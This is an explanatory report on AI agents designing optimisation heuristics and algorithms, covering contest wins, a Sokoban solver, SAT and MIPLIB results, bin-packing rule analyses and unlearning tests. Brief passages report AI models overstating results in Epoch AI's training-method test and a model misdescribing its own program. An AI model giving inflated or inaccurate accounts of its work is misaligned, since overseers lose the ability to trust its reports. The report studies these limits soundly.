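A problem can be new even if the general approach to it is well known. Sakana AI calls the delivery problem a variation of the travelling salesman problem, so a contestant can begin with standard methods for improving tours. But these methods need changes. A 2-opt move, for example, reverses part of the route. If that part contains both stops of one order, the courier would reach the drop-off before the pick-up.

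A contestant therefore needs moves that keep the stops in order, a way to exchange one delivery for another, and a quick way to compute how each change affects the route's length.

ALE-Agent got its strategies from people as well as from training. Imajuku and colleagues' prompts named simulated annealing and beam search, and explained how to design moves, evaluate solutions and speed up the code. The model still had to write the whole program and could ignore this advice, so the prompts weren't a framework in the sense used here. But the advice reduced the number of designs the model had to consider.

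The early results suggest that this mattered. ALE-Agent did well on problems that suited simulated annealing and struggled on those that needed another kind of algorithm. It was also weak at designing methods from experiments, which requires watching how a program behaves and working out why. Iwata says that before AHC058 the agent usually chose approaches the organisers had expected, and placed highly by implementing and tuning them better than most people. Even its winning program combined two standard methods, greedy construction and simulated annealing.

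Some newer models also use such methods more often without being told to. In FrontierOR, where the prompts gave no hints about algorithms, older models mostly handed the whole problem to Gurobi, while several newer ones more often wrote local searches, metaheuristics or hybrids.

Human contestants rely on the same well-known strategies, so the contests are still a fair comparison. The results are strong evidence that models can turn a general strategy into a complete heuristic for an unfamiliar problem, which is much of the work of designing one. There is much less evidence here about whether models can invent a new general strategy, because many of the problems don't require one.

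### Why a contest winner can lose to a mature solver

When coding agents wrote solvers from scratch for the travelling salesman problem, glass cutting and truck loading, their results were far behind those of expert solvers. This is consistent with the contest wins, because people in a contest have hours or days to write their programs, while the expert solvers had benefited from months or years of work.

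A contest also ranks programs against one another, so first place doesn't mean a solution is close to the best possible. Imajuku and colleagues note that people often beat the winning score when they keep working after a contest ends. Psyho's estimate for the 2026 final implies that a few more days of human work might have closed the gap.

The short running times also affect which solver wins. Suppose one solver comes within 3% of the best-known cost in two seconds and then stops improving, while another is still 5% above it after two seconds but comes within 0.1% after an hour. The first would win an AtCoder contest, but the second would easily win in Lv and colleagues' tests, where programs could run for up to an hour.

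When time is short, a designer has good reason to pick a suitable strategy quickly and make the code fast. Refinements that help a search escape from very good solutions may never be used, and a solver built for long runs can do badly. After an hour, GA-EAX, the leading travelling salesman solver in Lv and colleagues' study, did much worse with a population of 300 tours than with 100, probably because the larger population had not finished improving.

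Running time can't be the whole explanation, because results also depend on the strength of the human method used for comparison. Agents' flow-shop programs beat a basic human method in runs of up to 48 minutes, and FrontierOR's programs can run for up to an hour. In FrontierOR, Claude Fable 5's success rate fell by almost half when its programs were compared with specialist algorithms instead of Gurobi, under the same time limit.

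The models also differed, since none of the agents that wrote solvers from scratch in Lv and colleagues' study used an OpenAI model. A direct test would be to have OpenAI's contest system write a travelling salesman solver and compare that solver with GA-EAX on the same maps after ten seconds, a minute and an hour.

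## How much do stronger models, longer runs and human direction change the result?

In the academic experiments, coding agents had small budgets, and the solvers they wrote from scratch mostly lost to the best human ones. Several efforts from the second half of 2026 got better results with newer models, far more computing, or both. One programmer spent two weeks directing agents that wrote a Sokoban solver stronger than any published before. A Huawei team won a prize at the SAT Competition with a solver it had tuned using AI. Single agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra settled optimisation problems that had been open for years, in runs that averaged half an hour. But the model, the budget and the amount of human direction all varied across these efforts, so they don't show how much each contributed.

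### A Sokoban solver in two weeks

Sokoban is a puzzle game from 1982 in which a worker pushes boxes through a warehouse until every box stands on a goal square. The worker can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable. A solver takes a level and returns a list of moves that solves it. The list can be any length, and programmers compare solvers by how many levels they solve in a given time.

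*Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) presents Soksolv, a solver for which agents wrote all the code. The work took 14 days in a single session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5.5. That session started about 430 subagents, each with one piece of work, running on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. The model use would have cost about $3,500 at standard prices, though Healey had a $100 subscription. The experiments and benchmark runs took 15,000 processor-hours, roughly 500 times as much as an agent's full evaluations used in the flow-shop study.

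The solver to beat was Festival. Shoham's *Festival* reports that it was the first program to solve all 90 levels of XSokoban, an older benchmark. Healey ran Festival and Soksolv on the same hardware. With ten minutes per level, Soksolv solved 10 more levels than Festival in one standard suite of 3,272 and 18 more in another of 10,043. It solved 24 levels that no program had solved before, and on the levels that other solvers can solve, it was about 3.2 times as fast in total.

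Those leads are only 0.3% and 0.2% of the levels, and because the suites overlap, some of the extra solved levels may be counted twice. But the levels that Festival can't solve in ten minutes are among the hardest, so solving each extra one is a bigger improvement than its share of the total.

A typical position allows about 16 different pushes, so there are about a trillion possible sequences of ten. Much of Soksolv's basic design reduces that number:

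- It searches over pushes and ignores individual steps. Walking doesn't change the puzzle, so the program only has to work out which squares the worker can reach.
- It stores each position once. Two positions count as the same if the boxes are on the same squares and the worker can reach the same area. In one of Healey's examples, 56 sequences of three pushes lead to only 12 positions.
- It merges forced pushes. A box in a tunnel can only go straight on, so several pushes become one decision.
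- It drops hopeless positions. On one level, a box on any of 19 of the 69 floor squares can never reach a goal.
- It handles some closed-off areas first. Sometimes the worker can't enter an area because of boxes that will only move inwards. The worker has to deal with those boxes eventually, and waiting doesn't make it easier, so the program can ignore all other pushes for the moment. This is called PI-corral pruning.

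Sokoban programmers had used these techniques for years, and the agents could have known them from training. Earlier solvers use them too, so the techniques alone can't explain Soksolv's lead. The rest of the lead has to come from other ideas, better combinations of techniques or faster code.

Healey mostly contributed the rules and the way of working. The solver had to be written in Go and use at most 15 GB of memory. The agents could not use machine learning, read the code of rival solvers or store solutions to particular levels. Each experiment tested one hypothesis against a fixed version of the solver, starting from a brute-force search. Healey also steered the work throughout and did about half of it by dictating to a phone.

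Healey also set up two checks. A verifier that the agents could not edit replayed every solution move by move. Before a new pruning rule could be added, it had to pass a test showing that it would not cut off any of 2,632 known solutions. This test caught two faulty rules. Such faults are easy to miss, because the only symptom is that the solver fails on a level it could have solved.

Healey decided to start from scratch, and writes that building on an existing solver ties a project to design decisions its new developers don't know about. The flow-shop results fit this view, but those on glass cutting and the travelling salesman problem do not. Nobody has put the same two weeks of work into improving Festival, so it isn't clear whether starting from scratch helped.

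Healey also kept adding levels to the set used for measuring progress until it included both suites, so the final score does not come from held-out levels. The ban on stored solutions rules out the crudest overfitting, but a program with many adjustable rules can still be tuned too closely to the levels its developers measure it on. Running Soksolv and Festival on levels published after November 2026 would show how much of the lead carries over to new levels.

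### The AI prizes at the SAT Competition

Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) are hard to improve on because specialists have refined them for decades and compare them in regular competitions. The 2026 SAT Competition had separate prizes for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in each track. According to the competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers had to follow the same rules as the others but could not win the regular prizes.

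The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军*, reports that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the AI prize for satisfiable formulas in the parallel track. It also says that an AI-tuned solver could win only if it beat the best solver made without AI. The organisers' rules for the AI prizes don't include that condition; they give an award to the best AI-tuned and the best AI-generated solver in each track. The rules for the Experimental Track do have a similar requirement, that a solver outperform "any of the top three solvers" of the Main Track. The prize alone is therefore weak evidence that Huawei's solver beat the best conventional one.

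The best conventional solver in the parallel track was Mallob, which solved 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each. The runner-up solved 282, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the research group behind Mallob. Mallob also came first on unsatisfiable formulas, but the group mentions no win on satisfiable ones. The conventional solver to beat in Huawei's category was therefore probably a different program that was weaker overall.

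Huawei's team seems to have inherited most of its solver. The term "AI-tuned" implies an existing program, and 机器之心 describes a pipeline for tuning SAT solvers, although it doesn't name the original solver or give the number of formulas it solved. The pipeline could change the whole code repository, so the model had more freedom than in FunSearch or EoH. People supplied expert knowledge, and a computing cluster scored the candidates. The pipeline is built on LLM4AD_Next, a platform from Huawei and the group of Qingfu Zhang, one of the researchers behind EoH. The platform records which changes helped on which sets of formulas, so that later searches don't repeat old mistakes.

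How good such tuning looks depends on the solver it starts from and the solver it is compared with. Yiwen Sun and others report that AutoSAT, which rewrites heuristics inside existing SAT solvers, beat the older solver MiniSat and tuned versions of it on 12 of 19 sets of formulas. It beat Kissat, which is part of the solver that won the 2026 Main Track, on only four.

### Open problems in half an hour

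MIPLIB is a public library of mixed-integer programs, which are problems of minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Even problems labelled "easy" can be demanding, because the label means that at least one leading solver can finish within an hour, according to ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026). An open instance is one for which nobody has yet proved a solution optimal.

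Such a proof has to show that an upper bound and a lower bound are equal. In a minimisation problem, the value of any valid solution is an upper bound on the minimum, and an argument that no solution can go below some value gives a lower bound. The five items in the bin-packing example have sizes 6, 5, 2, 4 and 3, which add up to 20. Each bin holds 10, so any packing needs at least two bins. The altered scoring function packed the items into two, so its packing is optimal.

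Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, tested single agents on open instances from MIPLIB and several similar libraries. Each agent received a file with the problem and a short prompt to find and prove the best possible bounds. The prompt included an instruction to design custom algorithms. The agents could search the internet, and they ran for 30 minutes on average. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists the results of the first five tests:

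| MIPLIB instance | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | 11 minutes | Proved optimality |
| bppc6-06 | 20 minutes | Proved optimality |
| bab3 | 34 minutes | Proved optimality |
| momentum3 | 150 minutes | Better solution and better lower bound |
| comp12-2idx | 150 minutes | No improvement |

The second instance, bppc6-06, is a packing problem. In 2019, Gurobi found a solution with a value of 208 after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads. The agent proved that no better solution exists. The proof is an important result, but it provides little evidence about the agent's ability to design heuristics, because Gurobi had already found the optimal solution.

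The agents combined custom heuristics, tree searches and mathematical arguments, and used open-source solvers for linear subproblems. They also handled problems with millions of variables, but size is a poor guide to difficulty here. According to ojAlgo, a tiny mixed-integer program can be harder than a very large one.

Rybin's claim that a single agent "outperforms all human-designed software" at finding and proving optimal solutions within 30 to 60 minutes is too broad, because Rybin chose problems that this software had failed to solve. Gurobi solves many other instances to optimality in minutes, and an agent might be slower on those. Rybin also notes that in a few cases the optimal solution was already in the literature, where an agent with internet access could have found it.

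According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier, using 300 agents running Fable 5.2. Rybin concludes that one agent and short time limits are enough. But Anthropic used a different model, so the comparison doesn't show what the other 299 agents added. More agents could help most on problems that one agent cannot settle, such as comp12-2idx.

### A method for one instance or for many

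Rybin's agents and Healey's had different jobs. Write f(s, x) for the cost of solution s on instance x. An agent working on a single instance has to find

the s with the lowest f(s, x)

and it can throw its code away afterwards. The designer of a reusable heuristic h has to find

the h with the lowest average of f(h(x), x)

over instances that the designer has not seen, with a time limit on each run. In the first case, a program that only prints the answer is perfectly good. For the six-city map, such a program would print A–B–C–D–F–E–A and have a gap of zero, but it would be useless for any other map.

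A method for one instance can also exploit facts specific to that instance. Suppose an order has 30 items, each filling 60% of a bin. Their total size shows only that at least 18 bins are needed, but no two items fit in the same bin, so the minimum is 30. An agent that notices this can prove the minimum in one sentence, while a general solver without a rule for this case may spend hours comparing packings. If the next order contains some small items, the agent needs another argument.

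Rybin's neural-network test shows the same distinction. The agent had to choose 4.6 million numbers in an image classifier to minimise its error on a fixed set of training images, plus a penalty for large numbers. The resulting classifier was 100% accurate on those images but about 70% accurate on new ones, where a standard baseline reached 85%. The agent had followed the prompt, which covered only the training images.

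However, a general method can also set records on open instances. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten open instances on which one general local-search solver found better solutions than any known before. To find out whether an agent's code is reusable, someone would have to run the program it wrote for one packing instance, unchanged, on others of the same kind.

In another sense, Rybin's agent is already reusable. The prompt stayed almost the same for every problem, so the agent and its prompt together take in an instance and return a solution, as a complete solver does. But the language model has to run every time, so it is part of the finished heuristic by the test used earlier to separate the framework from the search loop.

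Which approach is cheaper depends on the number of instances. If an agent costs $20 per instance, Healey's $3,500 would pay for 175 instances, while running an agent on each of the 9,756 different levels in the two Sokoban suites would cost about $195,000. A company might prefer the agent for designing one factory layout, but a company that plans thousands of delivery routes a day needs a program that runs in seconds without a model, and it can spread a large design cost over all those routes.

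### Taking the researcher away

None of these efforts ran the same project with and without human direction. The closest comparison comes from mathematics, where agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, compares two runs at Anthropic:

| | First run | Second run |
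|---|---|---|
| Model | An internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | An early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction | A researcher | A lead agent |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for such proofs | Git and a shared database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |

The second proof was also a seventh as long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so those 2 billion tokens would cost about $80,000.

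The agents in the second run did not need a researcher to steer them, but people had done a good deal of the planning in advance. They supplied 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas proved in the first run. The model, the number of agents and the tools also changed, so the lower token count can't be attributed to the absence of a researcher or to any other single change.

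The result may also transfer poorly to heuristics. A proof is easy to divide among many agents, because a lemma that Lean has accepted stays valid whatever the other agents do. The parts of a heuristic depend on one another much more, as the experiments with seven evolved components showed, so someone has to keep testing the whole program. A thousand agents would probably help less with a heuristic, unless most of them tested separate ideas against the same version of the program, as Healey's agents did.

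### What the extra effort seems to buy

For a reusable solver, a long run seems to allow many small, tested improvements. Agents can write a working program quickly, but beating the best human-built solver takes many experiments, most of which probably fail. Healey's project had the time and computing for that, unlike the studies limited to 50 evaluations. For a single instance, a strong model may need much less time and computing, as three of Rybin's first five tests suggest.

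More controlled experiments support parts of this account. The wider search in the ALE-Bench tests showed that a larger budget can greatly improve the same model's results, at least when a search loop uses the results of earlier attempts. The *SimpleEvol* experiments showed that the choice of model matters too. The evidence on human direction is the weakest of the three, because no study in this area has removed only the person while keeping the model and budget fixed.

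The cases are harder to compare because they use different reference solvers. Festival was the best Sokoban solver available, but far fewer people have worked on Sokoban than on the travelling salesman problem. A travelling salesman solver built from scratch in two weeks might still lose to GA-EAX. People are also more likely to write up successful projects, and a programmer whose agents used 15,000 processor-hours without beating Festival would have had much less reason to publish.

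A small experiment could separate the effects of model strength, run length and human direction. It would use one problem with a strong human-built solver and held-out instances, and compare two models, two budgets, and either an expert who steers the agents or a fixed prompt. Four of the eight combinations would have the larger budget. If each of those used as much as Healey's project, together they would need about $14,000 of model use and 60,000 processor-hours. Each combination would need several repeats because agents' results vary between runs, but the total would still be modest for a large AI company.

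## Are the algorithms new, or known methods recombined?

Researchers who have examined heuristics written by language models have mostly found known methods in new combinations. Some of these combinations are useful, but other results get much of their score from a changed setting or an example in the prompt. A general inability to invent can't fully explain the scarcity of new methods, because AI recently supplied the main ideas for solving a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open for decades.

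A claim that an algorithm is new can mean three things, which need different evidence:

- **A better score.** The program must beat a strong human-written solver on held-out instances under equal conditions. It must also beat the same solver with well-chosen settings, since a better setting can improve a score without any new code.
- **A new combination of known parts.** Someone has to compare the program with published methods and find that nobody had put these parts together. Removing the parts one at a time then shows whether the combination matters.
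- **A new mechanism.** The program has to work for a reason that earlier methods did not exploit. Someone should be able to state that reason without the code and build another method on it.

### A smaller population did as well as four agents

The travelling salesman results of Lv and colleagues show how easily a better score can be mistaken for a better algorithm. GA-EAX, the solver that four agents tried to improve, breeds tours by edge assembly crossover. This operation replaces some legs of one tour with legs from another and joins any separate loops that result. These are the average gaps of the agents' versions and of the original program with populations of 300 and 100 tours:

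| Version of GA-EAX | Training maps | Held-out maps |
|---|---|---|
| Original, population 300 | 0.371% | 2.241% |
| Improved by Kimi K3 | 0.0060% | 0.0144% |
| Improved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0048% | 0.0203% |
| Improved by GLM-5.3 | 0.0084% | 0.0511% |
| Improved by GPT-6 Astra | 0.0035% | 0.0734% |
| Original, population 100 | 0.0217% | 0.0143% |

The agents cut the held-out gap by more than 96%, but this doesn't seem to be a breakthrough, because changing one number achieved at least as much (last row). The agents changed the population, the starting tours, the timing of the search phases, how the program selects crossovers and the local improvement of tours, but none of them replaced the crossover.

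These changes had some effect of their own, since all four versions easily beat the smaller population on the training maps. That advantage disappeared on the larger maps. GPT-6 Astra's version went from first among the agents to last, and the two largest maps account for 79% of its total held-out gap. GLM's version reached the best-known tour in eight of 210 held-out runs, compared with seven for the original population and one for the smaller one. The control therefore removes the main evidence that the agents had found a better algorithm, though it doesn't prove that they added nothing.

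Lv and colleagues consider the changes to the flow-shop solver more substantial. GPT-6 Astra added late acceptance, which compares each new schedule with one from several steps earlier instead of the current one. Kimi used the critical path, the chain of operations that determines when the last job finishes, to guide which jobs the program removes. Both techniques were already known, so these changes at most combine known methods in a new way. Lv and colleagues did not run a retuned version of the original flow-shop solver, so it isn't clear how much retuning alone would have improved it.

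### What FunSearch's bin-packing rules do

The bin-packing rules from FunSearch are short enough for people to analyze completely. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) does this for the two main ones and for the rule from Evolution of Heuristics.

The first rule is for bins of 150 units and items between 20 and 100 units, with every size equally likely. Its code is a list of eleven cases, which give each bin a score according to the space that would remain in it. In practice, it does the following:

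1. If the item would leave some bin with 7 units or fewer, choose a bin with one of the tightest fits.
2. Otherwise, use the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

An empty bin is always available, so the rule never has to leave between 8 and 21 units of space. Five of the eleven cases therefore make no difference, and Herrmann and Pallez could delete them.

The rule works because no item is smaller than 20 units. Suppose a bin has 60 units left and an item of 45 arrives. Best fit may put it there, which leaves 15 units that no later item can use. The evolved rule puts the item elsewhere and keeps the 60 units for an item of 53 to 60 units. This helps only if such an item arrives later. With 500 items, the rule used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit on average, but with fewer than 90 items it used more.

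The second rule, for bins of 100 units and item sizes from a Weibull distribution, is much harder to understand. If s is the item's size, b the space left in a bin and c the capacity, the code first computes

(b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

It makes this number negative unless the item fits exactly. Then it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score, although nothing about the problem suggests that a bin's neighbour should matter.

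Herrmann and Pallez had to run the rule and compare its choices, item by item, with those of worst fit, which picks the open bin with the most room. They found that the rule puts an item in a bin it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it behaves much like worst fit when that would leave more than about 20 units free in the bin, and opens a new bin when it wouldn't. The number 20 doesn't appear in the code. This description is approximate, and the rule sometimes departs from it.

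### A simpler rule with two thresholds

Both rules avoid leaving a space that is too large to waste and too small to use. Herrmann and Pallez turned this idea into a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave some bin with at most a units, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that would have at least b units left, chosen by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

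With a = 5, b = 24 and first fit, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the first kind of instance. On the Weibull instances, with a = 1, b = 21 and worst fit, it used 0.12% fewer than FunSearch's rule and 0.15% fewer than the one from Evolution of Heuristics. Choosing the thresholds and running all the experiments took a few minutes on a laptop.

The simple rule also did well on other distributions when there were many items and few very small ones. Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution while the evolved rules stayed fixed, so this part of the comparison favours the simple rule. But its two thresholds are easy to adjust, whereas it is hard to see what to adjust in a formula that depends on neighbouring bins.

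### Do the rules count as discoveries?

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the bin-packing rules FunSearch evolved are not a mathematical discovery. In their view, a discovery needs novelty, significance and some understanding of why the result holds, as well as better performance. They found no earlier research on online packing with the item sizes used in the FunSearch paper, so FunSearch had beaten general-purpose rules that don't use the known range of sizes, not methods designed for this problem. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of them mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the evolved rules.

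Readable code doesn't guarantee understanding. The Weibull rule's code is readable, but nobody could have predicted from it that the rule would beat best fit.

Herrmann and Pallez's argument is weaker on whether the rules contain an interesting idea, which they define as one that explains why a method works, can be stated without the code and can guide the design of new methods. The first FunSearch rule seems to meet this definition, since they worked out its behaviour mostly by reading it and then generalised it into a better rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed part of the same pattern in its behaviour. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs.

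For bin packing, the search probably found a useful combination of familiar rules with a small new twist, and people worked out why it was useful. But FunSearch also produced a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any that mathematicians had found, on a problem they had already studied.

### The evolved rules on other instances

A rule based on a real insight should keep working when the instances change, at least where that insight still applies. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved rules and five classic ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit, one of the classic rules, had the best overall average and came first or tied for first on ten of the 12 datasets.

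FunSearch's first rule came second overall. Its Weibull rule was the worst on every dataset, including one with Weibull item sizes but different parameters. It used on average 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with about 6% for best fit. The code-only version of Evolution of Heuristics generally did better than the full system here, although it had looked much worse in the original experiments.

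Sim and colleagues also tuned the numbers in the evolved rules with an automatic configurator, which changed the excess by less than 3% in either direction, averaged over the whole benchmark. They suggest that the rules are too specialised for any amount of tuning to help. But they tuned each rule on five instances of the kind it had evolved on, so they didn't test whether new numbers would have helped on other kinds. Five instances were also too few for the first FunSearch rule, whose excess on the largest of its original test sets rose from 2.47% to 5.16% after tuning. Herrmann and Pallez's experiments suggest that the idea behind that rule transfers when someone adjusts its thresholds to the new item sizes.

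### How examples in the prompt shape the result

Some of what looks like a model's invention may come from the prompt. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of a prompt influenced the generated code. They traced the input's influence on each piece of the output backwards through the model's layers. They tested six open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on designing optimisers for five problems with yes-or-no variables.

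Per token, the example code had the most influence in three of the six models, and the short instruction to refine the example or write something different had the most in the other three. The example's score had the least influence in all six. Scores are still useful, because the search loop uses them to choose the next example program, and SimpleEvol did worse without feedback that included them.

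Huang and colleagues then used this finding to build a better search. Their loop keeps a set of five good human-designed algorithms. Every tenth round, the model refines one of these, and in the other rounds it refines the best program so far or writes a different one. They compared this loop with six others, including EoH, ReEvo and LLaMEA, on 47 black-box problems, using three small commercial models. Each search could propose 100 programs. Their loop had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of model and problem set.

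On the continuous problems, Huang and colleagues' loop scored on average 22% to 23% higher than the best competitor with two of the models and about 1% lower with the third. Its five examples for these problems included CMA-ES and differential evolution, the human-designed methods that LLaMEA's programs had beaten in earlier experiments. The other loops had started from a random search, so Huang and colleagues had deliberately given theirs a large head start. When they removed the best examples, the loop's results became much worse.

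An example also continues to influence later programs. In one run, the 41st program came from a newly introduced example and had little in common with the first 40. The programs after it resembled it until the 51st, when another example changed the direction of the search again. A researcher who saw only the final program might credit the model with a design that came from the prompt.

Models also stay close to known methods when a search loop gives them less direction. Van Stein and colleagues remark that many generated algorithms are slight variations on familiar ones or retuned versions of earlier candidates. *MetaMuse* (2025) reports that models designing cache algorithms often changed the scoring function and left other parts of the design unchanged.

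### New code is not always a new algorithm

Huang and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the text and structure of programs, which can miss similarities in behavior or suggest ones that do not exist. Herrmann and Pallez's smoothed version of the first FunSearch rule has quite different code from the original, yet the two rules used the same number of bins on 68.8% of instances. Conversely, changing a single sign in best fit turns it into worst fit.

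Comparing outputs also doesn't show whether two programs use the same algorithm. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) had GPT-4o write many sorting programs, and every working one returned the same sorted list, whatever method it used. The paper therefore describes programs by features such as memory use and the operations they perform. It also notes that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they use the same algorithm.

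For heuristics, comparing the steps that programs take is more promising. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) records the sequence of intermediate solutions that each program produces and groups programs with similar sequences. Two programs that build a tour by adding cities in the same order would count as alike even if one uses a loop and the other recursion. Rewarding variety in these sequences improved FunSearch and EoH on three design tasks. But a program that behaves differently from the others in a population may still be an old algorithm, so someone also has to compare it with the literature.

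Another approach is to make the ideas explicit from the start. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) have the model search over design principles stated in words and write code only to test them. They report that this often transfers better to other problems than searching over code. Stating the principle also makes a claim of novelty easier to check, because a reader can search for it in earlier work. Someone still has to test whether the code follows the principle, since models can misdescribe their own programs, as one did in the 3D packing experiments.

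### Can a model reinvent what it has forgotten?

A model that writes simulated annealing was almost certainly trained on descriptions of it, so its code can't show whether it could have come up with the method on its own. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for shortest paths, and see whether the model could reinvent them. These are exact methods, not heuristics, but the question about invention is the same.

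For each algorithm, they trained a copy of the model to give readable answers that revealed nothing about it, a technique called unlearning. They then gave the copy programming tasks with time limits that normally require that algorithm. The copy could run code, submit solutions and receive criticism of failed attempts. Each algorithm had 128 attempts per model at each level of help. The table shows how many of the 20 algorithms each model recovered at least once:

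| | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 14 | 20 |

Without hints, none of the models recovered nine of the algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in more than half of their attempts, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct did so in only 9%. None of the three ever found Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications than the standard method.

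Even a short algorithm could be hard to reinvent. Moore's voting algorithm, one of the nine, finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds one for each match and subtracts one for each mismatch, and picks a new candidate when the counter reaches zero. The three models failed to find it in 384 attempts, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded every time with step-by-step hints, so it could write the program once it had the idea.

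Criticism of failed attempts raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%. The model still recovered only ten algorithms, so the criticism mostly helped it succeed more often on those it could already recover.

Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind. But unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities, which would make the rates too low. Gemma's score on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 82% to 46% after it unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in decompressing files. Its failure to reinvent that algorithm may therefore reflect weaker reasoning in general. The evidence from Qwen3-4B-Thinking is better, since its average score fell by only four points.

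In a gentler experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models unchanged but prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. This reduced the average success rate of four reasoning models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, by 23 percentage points. Names seem to help the models retrieve stored knowledge. However, the models still solved 92.5% of the algorithms' tasks at least once, compared with 98.8% without the restriction.

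These experiments are good evidence that small models depend heavily on recall. The models that have written the strongest solvers are far larger and newer, and nobody has repeated the unlearning test on them.

### New ideas for open problems

Using an open problem is another way to rule out recall, because there is no published solution to remember. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. A simple method sorts the possible links by weight and adds each one unless it would close a loop, but the sorting takes more than linear time, in which doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the work.

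The problem had been open for decades. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three researchers described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". The model was GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers' role was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

OpenAI has also published faster algorithms for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n operations for n measurements. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes AI-generated algorithms from October that need very slightly fewer. In November, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough, and that no method can do better in the standard model, where an algorithm may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Andreas Maier writes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that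 a computer has checked a proof of the result.

For a million measurements, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the new formula gives less than a quarter of the old value. The formulas leave out constant factors, so an algorithm with a better formula can still be slower on inputs of practical size. A theoretical algorithm can therefore be a major discovery without making any program faster. Heuristics that contain no new idea can still save a company money.

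The spanning-tree result is the strongest evidence here that a model can supply new ideas for an algorithm. It doesn't show whether those ideas are new mechanisms or a new combination of known techniques, but specialists had long failed to find them.

### A training method that the models had not seen

The results were much weaker when the goal was an empirical improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test from October in which models had to invent a method for training AI systems. People had recently found a good method that two of the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

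Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task either. They had prior exposure to the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether models can invent new methods.

Designing a training method resembles designing a heuristic for packing or routing. In both, the designer proposes a change, runs an expensive experiment and has to work out whether the idea, the settings or chance caused the result. Epoch AI's test also compares the models' work with a strong human idea that they could not have memorized, which few studies of heuristics do.

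### Why proof and empirical design may differ

One likely reason is that feedback on a heuristic is less informative than feedback on a proof. A proof has to be correct at every step, and a checker can often identify the step that fails. A heuristic's score depends on the instances, the time limit and the details of the code. If a promising new mechanism scores badly, the designer can't easily tell whether the idea or a setting is at fault.

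A full test of a heuristic can also take hours of computing, whereas a model can abandon a bad line of proof after a few pages of reasoning. Trying to invent a new heuristic might therefore not be worthwhile, even for a model capable of it.

The goal is also different, because a search for a deterministic linear-time algorithm has a definite target, and an algorithm that nearly meets it doesn't count. Someone who wants a better packing heuristic doesn't know how much improvement is possible, and any small gain counts as progress. A search that rewards small gains will tend to keep the existing design and adjust it.

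Finally, a good score covers only the instances tested, unlike a proof, which covers every input its theorem describes. For example, the changes to GA-EAX lost their advantage on larger maps.

The contrast may be smaller than these examples suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the spanning-tree ideas, is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the difference may come from the model. Researchers also rarely count the open problems on which AI fails. Epoch AI's result comes from a single task, and the models might have done better on a different one.
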